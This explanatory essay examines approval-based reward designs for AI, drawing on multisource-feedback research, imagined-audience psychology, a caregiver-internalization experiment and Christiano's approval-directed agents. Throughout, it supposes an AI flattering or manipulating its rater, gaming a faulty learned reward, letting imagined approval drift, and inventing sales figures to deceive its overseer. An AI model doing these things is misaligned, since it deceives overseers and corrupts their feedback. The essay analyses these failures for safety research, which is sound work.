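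Changing how the reward adds up opinions doesn't solve this. If five of the AI's ten colleagues approve of it, the average approval is 50%. After it creates 90 admirers, 95 of 100 approve, so the average is 95%, and a reward based on the total grows even faster. Counting only the approval of people on a list the AI cannot extend would keep the average at 50%. Byrnes's recognizer for selected people could enforce such a list, but somebody would have to update the list as colleagues come and go, and the AI might try to influence whom they add.

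The AI can also turn people already on the list into admirers. According to Hall, one singer at the Metropolitan Opera in New York gave parties for her claque, sang for its members and called them "my children". Some may have become real fans. Similarly, an AI that does Mara small favours and praises her judgement may win sincere approval that has little to do with its reports.

A designer could check for this by asking Mara to rate an old report again without reminding her of her first rating. If she gave it a 4 in January and gives it a 7 in June, the extra three points come from a change in Mara. Subtracting them from her newer ratings would remove the AI's reward for winning her over. But the AI may have taught her something that makes her second rating the better one, and it would then get no credit for that.

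## Comparing self-ratings with ratings from several other people

Asking Mara to rate an old report again can show whether her opinion has changed, but not whether anyone else shares it. Many employers collect ratings from several colleagues to give employees a fuller picture of their standing. In *multisource feedback*, also called 360-degree feedback, employees rate their own skills, such as planning or communication, and their superiors, peers and subordinates rate them on the same skills. The employer then shows each employee the results, usually with a separate average for each group. According to *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010), most organisations use the results to help people improve, though some also use them to decide promotions or raises.

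A designer could compare an AI's ratings of itself with ratings from several people and use the difference to correct the approval it infers. Workplace research gives mixed support for this. People's ratings of the same employee differ so much that a reliable average requires several raters, and employees who learn how others see them improve only slightly.

### How well self-ratings match other people's ratings

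In 1988 Michael Harris and John Schaubroeck combined earlier studies that compared ratings of the same employees. After correction for measurement error, supervisors' ratings correlated .62 with peers' ratings. Employees' ratings of themselves correlated only .35 with supervisors' ratings and .36 with peers' ratings.

Heidemeier and Moser found nearly the same in *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009). Across 115 samples with 37,752 people, self-ratings correlated .22 with supervisors' ratings, or .34 after correction. The uncorrected figure is low partly because two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate only about .5. But if employees knew their own performance perfectly, their self-ratings would still correlate about .71 (the square root of .5) with a single supervisor's ratings.

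Employees also tend to rate themselves higher than their supervisors do, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations in Western samples. If supervisors' ratings follow a bell curve, the average self-rating is higher than about 63% of them.

The gap varies between cultures. *The effect of other orientation on self-supervisor rating agreement* (Korsgaard, Meglino and Lester, 2004) cites research suggesting that people from collectivist cultures inflate their self-ratings less. In 1991, Jiing-Lih Farh and colleagues found that Taiwanese employees rated themselves lower than their supervisors rated them. But in 1993, Jiayuan Yu and Kevin Murphy found that workers in mainland China rated themselves higher than others rated them, much like Western workers.

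Agreement also varies with the type of job. Harris and Schaubroeck found less agreement about managers and professionals than about manual and service workers, perhaps because it is less clear what counts as good managerial or professional work. It is probably also unclear what counts as a good report.

These studies measure what employees think of themselves. Other researchers have asked employees to guess their supervisor's rating, hoping that the guess could replace the rating and save the supervisor time. Cho, Berry and colleagues (2023) combined the results in *Too good to be true?* and concluded that the guesses are generally not a good enough substitute. They were especially poor for *citizenship*, meaning helpful behaviour beyond the job itself, and in collectivist cultures. Kristin Harris connects the two findings in the summary *Supervisor Ratings*, noting that supervisors in those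 cultures were less likely to comment on such behaviour. Employees there may have had little evidence on which to base their guesses.

Guessing the supervisor's rating still seems better than rating oneself. In two field studies by Schoorman and colleagues, employees' answers agreed more closely with their supervisors' ratings when the employees tried to take the supervisor's view. A designer should therefore have the AI predict each colleague's rating before seeing it, instead of asking the AI how good its report is. The difference between the predicted and actual ratings measures only the inference gap, so an AI that correctly predicts a 7 given out of politeness will appear to have made no mistake.

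### How much of a rating depends on the rater

Ratings from colleagues are also a weaker standard for judging self-ratings than they seem. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two groups of more than 2,000 managers. Each manager had ratings from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The individual rater's own tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one group and 53% in the other, more than twice as much as the managers' performance (21% and 25%). Random error accounted for 11% and 18%.

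Scullen and colleagues found that the rater's position in the organisation mattered little. Viswesvaran and colleagues similarly reported in *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions on convergence* (2002) that two people at the same level disagreed about as much as two people at different levels. If that is right, it makes little difference whether an AI asks a boss and a subordinate or two bosses.

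Hoffman and colleagues disagree. They used a statistical model that allows raters in the same position to share part of their view, and attributed 55% of the variation to individual raters and 22% to position. General performance accounted for only about 4%, and performance on particular skills for 7%. The shared views of bosses correlated .86 with those of peers, but only .55 with those of subordinates. An AI that asked only senior people would therefore miss much of what their subordinates think.

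*The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, a later analysis by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, supports Hoffman's team on position but not on general performance. It used two samples of several hundred employees and averaged the answers to related questions. General performance then accounted for 27% to 39% of the variation, and the rater's position for 31% to 58%. Averaging the raters within each position reduced the share due to individual raters to 9% in one sample and 4% in the other.

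The reliability of such ratings depends on what one wants to learn from them. If differences between bosses, peers and subordinates count as noise, Jackson and colleagues estimate the reliability of the averages at .31 in one sample and .52 in the other. If those differences count as real information, the estimates rise to .81 and .84. They therefore recommend averaging ratings from people in the same position, but not across positions.

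Even when two supervisors disagree, both may be right. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues describe one supervisor who sees an employee deal with clients and another who sees the same employee manage logistics. They also mention research in fields such as healthcare, where ratings by two people who watched the same worker at the same time had a reliability of about .8. This is encouraging for an AI that writes reports, because all its readers see the same document, though they may still want different things from it.

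With an approval reward, a rater's personal view is often what the agent needs to know. Suppose Priya hates charts and gives a report a low rating because it is full of them. An AI that wants Priya's approval should learn this taste, though someone measuring the report's quality might treat it as noise. The AI should correct only for her general habit of giving high or low scores. Workplace studies often can't separate a rater's taste from that habit, because different employees have different raters. A designer can separate them by having the same readers rate many reports by different writers.

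| Reader | Rating of the AI's report | Reader's average for all writers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Tomas | 8 | 9 | –1 |
| Priya | 5 | 3 | +2 |

Tomas gave the AI the highest rating, but it was slightly low by his standards. Priya's 5 is the most favorable of the three ratings when each is compared with what that reader usually gives. Adjusting for each reader's average works only if the readers have seen similar reports, since Priya's average could also be low because she gets the worst ones.

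### How many raters a stable average needs

The *inter-rater reliability* of a rating is the correlation expected between the ratings that two people independently give the same employees. Conway and Huffcutt (1997), in *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings*, found an average of .30 for subordinates, .37 for peers and .50 for supervisors. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, found .52 for supervisors. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) gives a higher estimate of .65, based on 132 samples and a different method of combining them. Supervisors agreed less about managers (.57) than about other employees (.68), so the paper advises against using one figure for every job.

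Averaging helps because the raters' individual peculiarities partly cancel out. The *Spearman-Brown formula* shows by how much. If *r* is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters, then:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* – 1) × *r*)

For three subordinates, this gives 3 × 0.30 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.30) = 0.56.

| Raters | One | Three | Five | Ten | Number needed for .80 |
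|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinates (.30) | .30 | .56 | .68 | .81 | 10 |
| Peers (.37) | .37 | .64 | .75 | .85 | 7 |
| Supervisors, 1997 estimate (.50) | .50 | .75 | .83 | .91 | 4 |
| Supervisors, 2024 estimate (.65) | .65 | .85 | .90 | .95 | 3 |

A common target is a reliability of .80, which takes four supervisors or ten subordinates, and few people have that many who know their work well. With two subordinates rating each person, as in Scullen's data, the formula gives a reliability of only .46.

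Reliability also determines how far an AI should change its mind after seeing an average. The usual rule is:

best estimate = usual score + reliability × (new average – usual score)

Suppose subordinates usually give reports like the AI's a 6, but three of them give the latest one an average of 4. The best estimate of what subordinates in general would think is 6 – 0.56 × 2 = 4.9. If ten of them gave it that average, the estimate would be 4.4. An AI that used the three raters' average of 4 as its estimate would overreact to their particular tastes. But if it wants to know what those three people think, it shouldn't apply this correction, because their tastes are part of what it is trying to estimate.

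The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters judge independently. In *Effects Of Peer Ratings On Supervisor Ratings Of Job Performance*, Shore, Tashchian and Forrester had students play supervisors and rate an invented employee after seeing ratings that supposedly came from co-workers. Seeing these ratings raised the scores of poor performers and lowered those of good ones. The AI's readers should therefore submit their ratings before they see anyone else's.

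Averaging also can't remove an error that all the raters share, such as politeness, however many of them the AI asks.

### What happens when people learn how others rate them

Feedback usually improves performance, but it often makes it worse. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 measured effects in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996). On average, people who received feedback on their work did 0.41 standard deviations better than those who received none, which puts a typical recipient above about 66% of the people without feedback. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance, which is more than chance would explain.

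In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that news of failure and news of success differ in their average effect. They think the effect depends on where feedback directs a person's attention. Feedback tends to help when people think about the details of the task and how to do it better. Praise can lead people to think about themselves as easily as criticism can, for example about whether they are competent or what the boss thinks of them, and feedback then helps less and can do harm.

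Their comparisons fit this explanation. The average effect was 0.09 when the feedback included praise and 0.34 when it didn't. It was 0.08 when the feedback threatened people's self-esteem and 0.47 when the threat was low. The effect was larger when the feedback gave the correct answer (0.43) than when it didn't (0.25). These comparisons are between different studies, which also differed in their tasks and participants, so they support the theory but don't prove it.

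The theory poses a problem for multisource feedback, which gives employees many other people's opinions of them. In a 2000 article, DeNisi and Kluger argue that 360-degree systems typically have features that make them less effective.

In 2005 James Smither, Manuel London and Richard Reilly combined 24 studies that followed employees' ratings after multisource feedback, and found modest improvements. Ratings from supervisors and subordinates rose by about 0.15 standard deviations, and ratings from peers by only 0.05. An increase of 0.15 would move an employee from the middle of the group to a position above about 56% of it. Some of that increase may come from raters seeing an improvement because they expected one.

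People differ in how much they improve, and Smither and colleagues argue that feedback helps most when someone sees a need to change and takes action. For example, in a five-year study that Smither published with Alan Walker in 1999, managers who met their subordinates to discuss the ratings improved more than managers who didn't. The same managers also improved more in years when they held these meetings than in years when they didn't. Keener managers may have been more likely to hold meetings, which could explain the first result but not easily the second.

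Like Kluger and DeNisi, later reviewers have found that feedback has positive effects on average but that the effects vary widely. In 2020 Benedikt Wisniewski and colleagues combined 435 studies of feedback in education and found an average effect of 0.48, with large differences between studies. A review for managers by the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa) describes the same pattern.

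### Which findings apply to an AI

A person has to read feedback, accept it and decide to act on it. An AI's designer can skip these steps by using the difference between a colleague's rating and the AI's prediction of it as an error signal in training. The small improvements that Smither and colleagues found partly reflect people's reluctance to change, so they are a poor guide to how much an AI could learn from the same ratings.

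An AI with an approval reward can learn to ignore bad ratings, so the error signal from those ratings should reach its world model even when the AI would choose not to look at them.

Kluger and DeNisi's advice to direct attention to the task also applies to an AI, though partly for a different reason. A rating of 4 doesn't show which part of the report was bad, so the AI may think Mara dislikes its conclusions when she only objected to a chart. If she comments on the chart, the AI knows what to fix. An AI with an approval reward might also try to improve Mara's opinion of it instead of improving its report, much as people do when feedback makes them think about themselves.

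The findings about raters apply in full as long as people do the rating. An AI's calm won't make Priya rate more generously or make two supervisors agree, so a designer has to make many of the same choices as an employer.

The best raters are those who can see the work they are rating. Loignon and colleagues (2024) found that how well each group's ratings predict a leader's effectiveness depends partly on how observable the rated behaviour is. The person who commissioned a report can judge whether it answered the question, but a colleague who checked the sources can better judge its accuracy, so averaging their ratings would hide where they differ.

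Employers often collect these ratings once a year, but an AI can finish hundreds of reports in that time. Asking ten people to rate each one would soon exhaust them, and tired raters may give every report the same score. The designer could instead send each report to one or two readers in rotation. Ten ratings spread over ten reports are weak evidence about any one report, but they show reasonably well what people think of the AI's work in general, provided its quality hasn't changed much between reports.

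Raters are franker when they are anonymous. In a 1994 experiment by David Antonioni, subordinates who had to identify themselves rated their managers higher than those who answered anonymously. A go-between could replace each name with a permanent code so that the AI could still correct for each rater's habits. The AI would then learn that rater 14 is always harsh without knowing that this is Priya, though it could no longer check its beliefs about Priya in particular.

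Ratings are also higher when they have consequences. In 1997 I. M. Jawahar and Charles Williams combined 22 studies and found that ratings used for decisions such as pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings used for research or development. Many employers therefore don't use multisource feedback to set pay. A designer can't fully copy this rule, because any rating that changes the approval the AI infers also changes its reward. But the designer can control whether a rating has consequences for people. If a low score for the AI's report could cost the colleague who supervises it a bonus, readers will have a reason unrelated to the AI to rate the report generously.

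## Deciding what approval from imagined audiences should count for

If an AI suspects it has misread Mara's opinion, it can ask her again. But people also care about the opinions of those they cannot ask. A man may keep his kitchen the way his late mother liked it, a believer may admit to a lie because of what a saint would think, and some people try to live up to a character in a television series. The mother, the saint and the character are each an *imagined audience*, meaning an absent, dead, fictional or generalized person whose reaction the agent imagines.

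A thought alone can trigger an approval reward, so imagined audiences will produce reward unless the designer prevents it. Allowing this can keep an agent's behavior steady when nobody is watching, which may be most of the time for an AI that works alone. But an imagined audience can't correct the agent's mistakes about what that audience approves of. For example, the man's mother can't tell him that she never minded dirty dishes, though that may be true.

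### The looking-glass self and the generalized other

In 1902 the sociologist Charles Cooley described the *looking-glass self*. People imagine how they appear to someone, imagine how that person judges that appearance, and then feel pride or shame. The feeling depends on who is judging. In Cooley's examples, people are ashamed to seem evasive in front of someone straightforward, or cowardly in front of someone brave. An approval reward follows much the same steps, with the approval the agent infers taking the place of the imagined judgement.

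The philosopher George Herbert Mead, whose lectures appeared as a book in 1934, added an audience that isn't a specific person. A child playing shop takes one role at a time, but a child playing baseball has to know what all the other players expect, and gradually learns to see themselves as the whole team would. Mead called this shared point of view the *generalized other*. An AI could likewise imagine what "people here" would think of a report instead of what Mara would think. No single person could correct the AI's guess, but a random sample of colleagues could.

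Later psychologists kept both ideas. Anthony Greenwald distinguished three audiences that people try to satisfy: other people, themselves, and the groups whose standards matter to them. Research on teenagers uses the term "imaginary audience" for the feeling that everyone is watching. Ryan and Kuczkowski's study of 850 adolescents, *The Imaginary Audience, Self-Consciousness, and Public Individuation In Adolescence*, proposed that this feeling is normal in early adolescence and fades if relationships with parents are secure, but persists if they are not. That would suggest that dependable approval from real people can weaken the feeling of being watched. But the study compared adolescents at a single time, so it could not track whether the feeling faded.

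### Experiments with absent audiences

The psychologist Mark Baldwin tested whether just thinking of someone changes how people judge themselves. He published the first of these experiments with John Holmes in 1987. According to a summary from McGill University, where Baldwin ran a laboratory, 40 women pictured the faces of either two acquaintances from campus or two older relatives, and later rated how much they enjoyed a sexually permissive story. Their ratings tended to suit the audience they had pictured, and there was some evidence that a small mirror in the room strengthened the effect by making them self-conscious.

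In the second experiment, 60 men pictured someone and then experienced a failure. Among those who were self-conscious, the men who had pictured a person whose acceptance depended on success judged themselves harshly, while those who had pictured a more accepting person did not.

In 1990 Baldwin and colleagues showed people faces too briefly for them to notice. Psychology graduate students rated their own research ideas lower after seeing their department chair scowl than after seeing someone else look approving. Both the person and the expression differed, so either could explain the result. The next experiment avoided this problem by showing Catholics a disapproving picture of either the Pope or a stranger. They rated themselves lower only after seeing the Pope, and less observant Catholics did not react even to him. An approval reward would predict this, since disapproval should hurt only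 when it comes from someone who matters to the person.

No one seems to have published an exact replication of these experiments, and similar ones have replicated poorly. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), large preregistered studies failed to reproduce earlier priming effects, and most priming theorists have abandoned the research. These failures most weaken the evidence from the experiments with unnoticed faces. Deliberately picturing a grandmother is a stronger and more natural prompt, but that experiment divided 40 women between two audiences and again by mirror condition, so each group was small.

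Baldwin's later results add little support. In a 1994 study, the name of a critical or accepting person affected people's self-evaluations only if they saw it subliminally or were self-conscious. In a 2003 study, a tone that people had learned to associate with rejection tended to make women more self-critical, but on some measures it had the opposite effect on men. An effect that needs special conditions or changes direction is more likely to be due to chance.

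In 2008 Wendi Gardner and Megan Knowles had participants work in front of a picture of either a favourite television character or one they cared less about. Compared with the other character, the favourite improved performance on familiar tasks and worsened it on unfamiliar ones, as a real audience tends to do, although the participants knew that neither character existed. The result is uncertain, however. In 1983 Charles Bond and Linda Titus combined 241 studies of real audiences and found that the presence of other people explained at most about 3% of the variation in performance, so a small experiment could easily miss or exaggerate the effect of a picture.

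Jaye Derrick and colleagues, also in 2008, found that people with low self-esteem described themselves as closer to the person they wanted to be after thinking about their favourite celebrity. Thinking about someone they were close to did not have this effect. Derrick's team suggested that a celebrity is safe to feel close to because there is little risk of rejection. The same safety means a fan never finds out what the celebrity would think of them. But the participants might have come to see some of the celebrity's qualities in themselves, without imagining any approval. Like Baldwin's experiments, these two seem to have had no large preregistered replication.

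Everyday examples, such as the man with the tidy kitchen, are probably better evidence than any of these experiments that imagined audiences matter, but they do not show how strong the effect is.

### Byrnes's account of pride

Real approval from an admired person is rare, but anyone can imagine it at any time. Byrnes thinks each such thought produces a faint version of the reward that real approval would bring, a feeling sometimes called pride, and that people become addicted to it. He would not be surprised if a typical person thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, usually without noticing.

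When someone important to Byrnes compliments one of his blog posts, he has a strong urge to reread it immediately. This used to puzzle him, since he already knows what the post says. He now thinks that as he rereads each paragraph, he is faintly imagining the other person reading and liking it.

A designer can't make imagined approval unimportant just by making each instance weak, because frequency could easily matter more than strength. Suppose a compliment from Mara is worth 2 points of reward and comes once a week, while each thought the AI has about how she sees it is worth only 0.001 points. If the AI has 10,000 such thoughts a day, which is a guess, imagined approval earns it 70 points a week, 35 times as much as the compliment.

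These small rewards also shape a person's self-image. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, that person will tend to think they really want to walk and that reading is a bad habit. If their friends admired well-read people instead, the same person would blame restlessness for keeping them from their books.

A simple explanation is wishful thinking. It would be nice to be the kind of person one's friends admire, so people find reasons to believe that they are. Byrnes used to accept this, but now thinks the cause is subtler. He also rejects the idea of a special instinct for self-deception, which he considers implausible as neuroscience. His own explanation has two steps:

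1. Thinking about oneself usually involves some idea of how one looks to others, so "me, out walking" feels good if the people one admires like walking.
2. People experience a desire as truly their own if it still seems good when they think about themselves having it.

This explanation does not require a false belief, since the reader knows that they read every night and rarely walk. Their friends' opinions change which desire they identify with, and Byrnes thinks this affects what they use willpower to do and how they would change themselves if they could. Wishful thinking about oneself would not so easily explain why someone sets an alarm to go walking. The difference matters to a designer because better evidence would correct wishful thinking but would not change this kind of self-image.

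*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways pride can begin. Bob may become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine. Or he may love wine first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and feel proud because he resembles them. In the second case, Bob chooses his imagined audience to fit a desire he already has. Byrnes prefers this route for an AI because he expects an AI that starts from someone's approval to learn whatever wins approval, including deception. The second route depends on the AI starting with a good desire, since the same process would make it just as proud of a bad one.

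### A learned reward that replaces the caregiver

No experiment has tested this kind of pride in a machine, but Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a simple version of its main component in *Value Internalization*. Their agent learns from a caregiver's rewards and then has to continue without the caregiver.

The agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green goal. It can turn or step forward, and each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. While the caregiver is present, reaching the goal earns 0.4. If the goal is four steps away, going there yields a total of 0.4 – 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. After the caregiver leaves, the same trip yields –0.18, so the agent does better by staying where it is.

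An ordinary learning agent practised for 6,000 episodes with the caregiver and became good at reaching the goal. When the caregiver left, its performance quickly fell to zero.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then added an *internal social reward* model, a second neural network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. The agent's total reward is:

*U* = *R*ₑ + *P* × *R*ₛ + (1 – *P*) × *R*ᵢ

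*R*ₑ is the reward from the environment (here, the cost of moving), *R*ₛ is the caregiver's reward, and *R*ᵢ is the internal model's prediction of it. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so the prediction takes over when the caregiver leaves. The steps are:

1. While the caregiver is present, the agent learns from the caregiver's rewards and stores them.
2. The internal model trains on the stored rewards to reduce its squared error. Most actions earn nothing, so each batch of examples includes a balanced share of larger rewards.
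3. After the caregiver leaves, the agent keeps learning, but from the internal model's rewards.

With this addition, the agent kept reaching the goal as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn something new without the caregiver. Agents that had trained with one obstacle moved to grids with five and practised for another 6,000 episodes using only their internal reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then tested them on 100 unfamiliar episodes, scoring them by the reward the caregiver would have given. These agents did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and were not measurably worse than agents that still received the caregiver's rewards. With only ten runs of each kind, a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

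In a further experiment, on helping, a boulder blocked another player's path to the goal, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player arrived. After the caregiver left, agents with an internal reward kept moving the boulder out of the way, while agents without one stopped.

The internal reward failed when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained a version of it on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose, but it reached the goal less and less often. It had found a loop that the faulty model rewarded, and it kept repeating that loop instead of going to the goal.

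The internal model's error fell about tenfold with each doubling of the data. If that held across the whole range, training on a twelfth of the data would make the error nearly 4,000 times as large. Real social feedback is much scarcer than feedback in a simulated grid, so an AI's model of Mara may be closer to the faulty model than to the good one.

This caregiver was also easier to learn from than any person, because the agent received its reward as a number and did not have to infer an opinion, and because the caregiver was never polite or mistaken. If Mara says "great" about 95% of good reports and 70% of bad ones, and each "great" is worth 1 point, an accurate internal model of her will predict an average of 0.95 points for good reports and 0.70 for bad ones. The AI will then keep rewarding itself generously for bad work after she leaves.

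Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out another way an agent can learn the wrong lesson. A caregiver might praise the agent for moving the boulder, because that is its part of the job. A simple agent would conclude that moving boulders was the aim and keep moving them when nobody needed to pass. To avoid this, an agent has to work out why the caregiver approved.

### The objection that nothing corrects imagined approval

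In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes describes Alex, who admires Hugh and believes that Hugh values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval but would not want to win it by a trick, because the Hugh he imagines is appalled by the idea. Since what matters is Alex's belief about Hugh, Alex can take pride in being honest even if the real Hugh lies constantly.

An imagined judge also can't be bribed or brainwashed. As Byrnes notes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, nobody who wants to live up to a cartoon character tries to manipulate the character into liking them. His imaginary pessimist replies that some people write fan fiction in which their hero compliments them. The reply is a joke, but it identifies the weakness that the agent itself decides what the imagined character says.

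A reader of the post about Alex objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback loop corrects it. The reader also doubted that "fictional approval" motivates much important work, because people who work on philosophy or long-term strategy seem to want the approval of other living people.

Byrnes replied that he has no plan for making AI safe and that the post doesn't contain one. He studies what people sometimes do because it shows what a brain can do, even if most people do something else. He thinks some people act on their self-image when they are confident that nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. In his view, this motivation grows out of a lifetime of other people's approval but differs from planning to win more of it.

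The reply is a reasonable defence of studying pride, but it doesn't answer the objection. It explains why a self-image might survive without an audience, but the reader worried that a mistaken self-image would survive too. The faulty model in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment is an example of that.

Another reader asked what would happen if an AI came to want approval from its many copies instead of from people. Unlike a saint, the copies could answer, but they would probably share its mistakes. Their values could drift together as the copies confirmed each other's views.

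### Whether the agent needs occasional real contact

Byrnes has argued both sides of this at length. His pessimistic argument is that people behave well partly because there is always some chance of being caught, and that they start behaving badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. A very capable AI might know that it would never be caught, so nothing would restrain it.

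His optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. This is only one case, and a prime minister meets people every day, so we can learn little about isolation from it. Byrnes's observations about himself are more relevant. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures being caught, even if the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. Yet he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public, although he knows that some will think less of him. If he simply feared disapproval, we would expect the opposite, so he concludes that he is protecting his pride in being honest and correct. One reader suggested that he may also expect people to agree with him eventually, in which case real approval would still matter to him, but he would be willing to wait for it.

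The disagreement depends largely on how learned reactions change when nothing confirms them. Byrnes compares secret wrongdoing to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately remove the fear. Similarly, someone sure that nobody will discover a lie may still feel bad about it, because the situation resembles others in which people found out.

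If the AI's reactions keep learning, the bad feeling about lying should gradually fade, because nothing bad happens after each undiscovered lie. If they stop learning, the feeling can last, but it may end up attached to the wrong things, as with any predictor that stops learning. Real contact helps with both problems, which is why the pessimist considers it necessary. The optimist hopes that the need for contact depends on some adjustable setting in the brain, which a designer could change in a machine, but nobody has identified such a setting.

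Byrnes currently thinks that some motives of this kind can survive even an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. Until someone shows how, it seems safer to assume that an AI needs contact and to work out how much. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner offer a starting point in their discussion of when a learner is ready for independence. The caregiver should keep giving feedback until the improvement from another round no longer justifies the effort. To apply this rule, a designer has to know how accurately the AI models its audience and how quickly that accuracy declines.

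### Measuring drift

Scoring an agent by what its absent caregiver would have said can also work for a real person. The designer picks reports at random from those that the AI wrote while Mara was away. For each one, the designer records the approval that the AI imagined and then asks Mara for her own rating. The record should come from the signal that feeds the reward, because the AI may describe her opinion correctly and still be rewarded for a better one. Then:

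drift = (imagined – actual, now) – (imagined – actual, at the start)

Suppose the AI initially imagines an average rating of 6.5 and Mara gives an average of 6.0. Six months later it imagines 7.4 and she gives 6.1. The gap has grown from 0.5 to 1.3, a drift of 0.8. If the gap on individual reports has a standard deviation of about 2 points and the designer checks 100 reports each time, the standard error of the drift is 0.28, so a drift of 0.8 is unlikely to be chance. With 25 reports each time, the standard error would be 0.57, and the designer could not confidently rule out chance.

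The drift figure does not show whether the AI or Mara has changed. Asking Mara to rate old reports again can help here too, if the AI also judges them again.

| Imagined ratings of the old reports | Mara's new ratings of them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No drift |
| Higher | Unchanged | The imagined Mara has become more generous |
| Unchanged | Lower | Mara's standards have risen and the AI has not noticed |
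| Higher | Higher | The AI has kept up with a change in Mara, or has caused it |

A saint or a dead parent can't rate anything, so the designer can't compare the imagined approval with real ratings and has to look for bias instead. The designer can describe the same doubtful act twice, once as the AI's own and once as a colleague's. If the imagined saint forgives the AI 60% of the time and the colleague 40%, the difference comes from the AI's interests, not the saint's principles. People who know the saint's writings could also judge some of the cases. Neither method would detect an imagined saint who had become equally lenient towards everyone but still sounded authentic.

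### What imagined approval should be worth

When the people an AI imagines can also give real ratings, a designer could treat their imagined approval as a provisional reward and correct it later. Suppose the AI imagines that Mara would give a report 8, and receives 8 points at once. If she later rates it 4, the AI loses 4 points, which leaves it with her actual rating. If Mara rates only one report in ten, chosen at random, the designer can multiply each correction by ten. Across ten reports like this one, the AI first receives 80 points and then loses 40 from the single correction, which leaves an average of 4 per report.

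On average, the AI then gains nothing by imagining a kinder Mara, but it still has a reason to work well when she is away. The method works only if the AI doesn't know which reports she will rate and gets the advance only once per report, since it could otherwise collect the same advance 10,000 times a day. The corrections are also large and rare, so learning from them would be slow and unsteady. And they are only as accurate as Mara's ratings, which she may inflate to be polite.

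An audience that can never respond can't correct the reward an AI gives itself for imagining that audience's approval. A cautious designer could let the audience's disapproval count but not its praise. The AI would gain nothing by inventing admirers, and would still get negative reward for doing something that an imagined saint would condemn. But it might learn not to think about the saint, as people learn not to think about their critics. It would also take no pride in pleasing the saint, and pride is the part of the human example that Byrnes hopes might keep an AI honest when it is alone.

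## Choosing actions by an overseer's predicted rating

An AI that wants the approval of its overseer, Mara, can try to bring about a high rating later, or it can do what she would approve of now. The difference matters most when deceiving her would earn the AI a higher rating.

Let *M*₀ be Mara as she is now. Let *M*ₐ be Mara after the AI has taken action *a*, believing whatever the action has led her to believe. An agent that uses *future evaluation* picks the action with the highest expected rating from the later Mara:

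choose *a* to maximise *E*[rating given by *M*ₐ]

An agent that uses *current evaluation* picks the action that the present Mara would rate highest if she knew what it involved:

choose *a* to maximise *E*[rating of *a* by *M*₀]

Suppose sales have fallen and the AI has to report on them. It can say they fell, or it can invent better figures, in which case Mara has a 5% chance of finding out.

| Plan | Expected rating later | Rating of the plan now |
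|---|---|---|
| Report the fall | 6 | 8 |
| Invent better figures | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 | 1 |

Future evaluation favours the invented figures over honesty, while current evaluation does the opposite. If the AI gets better at lying, it becomes more likely to lie under future evaluation but not under current evaluation, which uses Mara's rating of the plan before she hears the lie. This protection works only if the AI's prediction takes the lie into account. If its model of Mara treats the plan as "write an encouraging report", it may predict a rating of 9.

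An agent that uses current evaluation is *approval-directed*, and the person whose judgement it acts on is its *overseer*.

### Christiano's proposal

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, in an essay available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In the essay's example, a human called Hugh oversees an AI called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, so he can oversee many AIs. Arthur can also predict the rating Hugh would give if he had assistants, powerful computers and far more time than a real decision allows.

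Christiano argues that this makes design mistakes easier to correct. An AI with a fixed goal may keep pursuing it even if its designers chose it badly, and has a reason to hide the problem from them. Arthur would help correct a flaw in its design if Hugh approved. Christiano also expects mistakes to be milder. For example, if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will work half-heartedly, and people will soon notice.

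Arbital's *Act based agents*, also by Christiano, compares the right interpretation of a user's wishes to the middle of a huge crater. An AI that starts anywhere in the crater will at least ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which should eventually lead it to the middle.

Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying, so it crosses. Hugh could instead keep 1 for the best action but give –1,000 for crossing a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for staying off one that would have held. Arthur then expects about –9 for crossing and 0.9 for staying, so it stays.

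The main drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess, for example, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the ones that win.

### Demski's comparison and two difficulties

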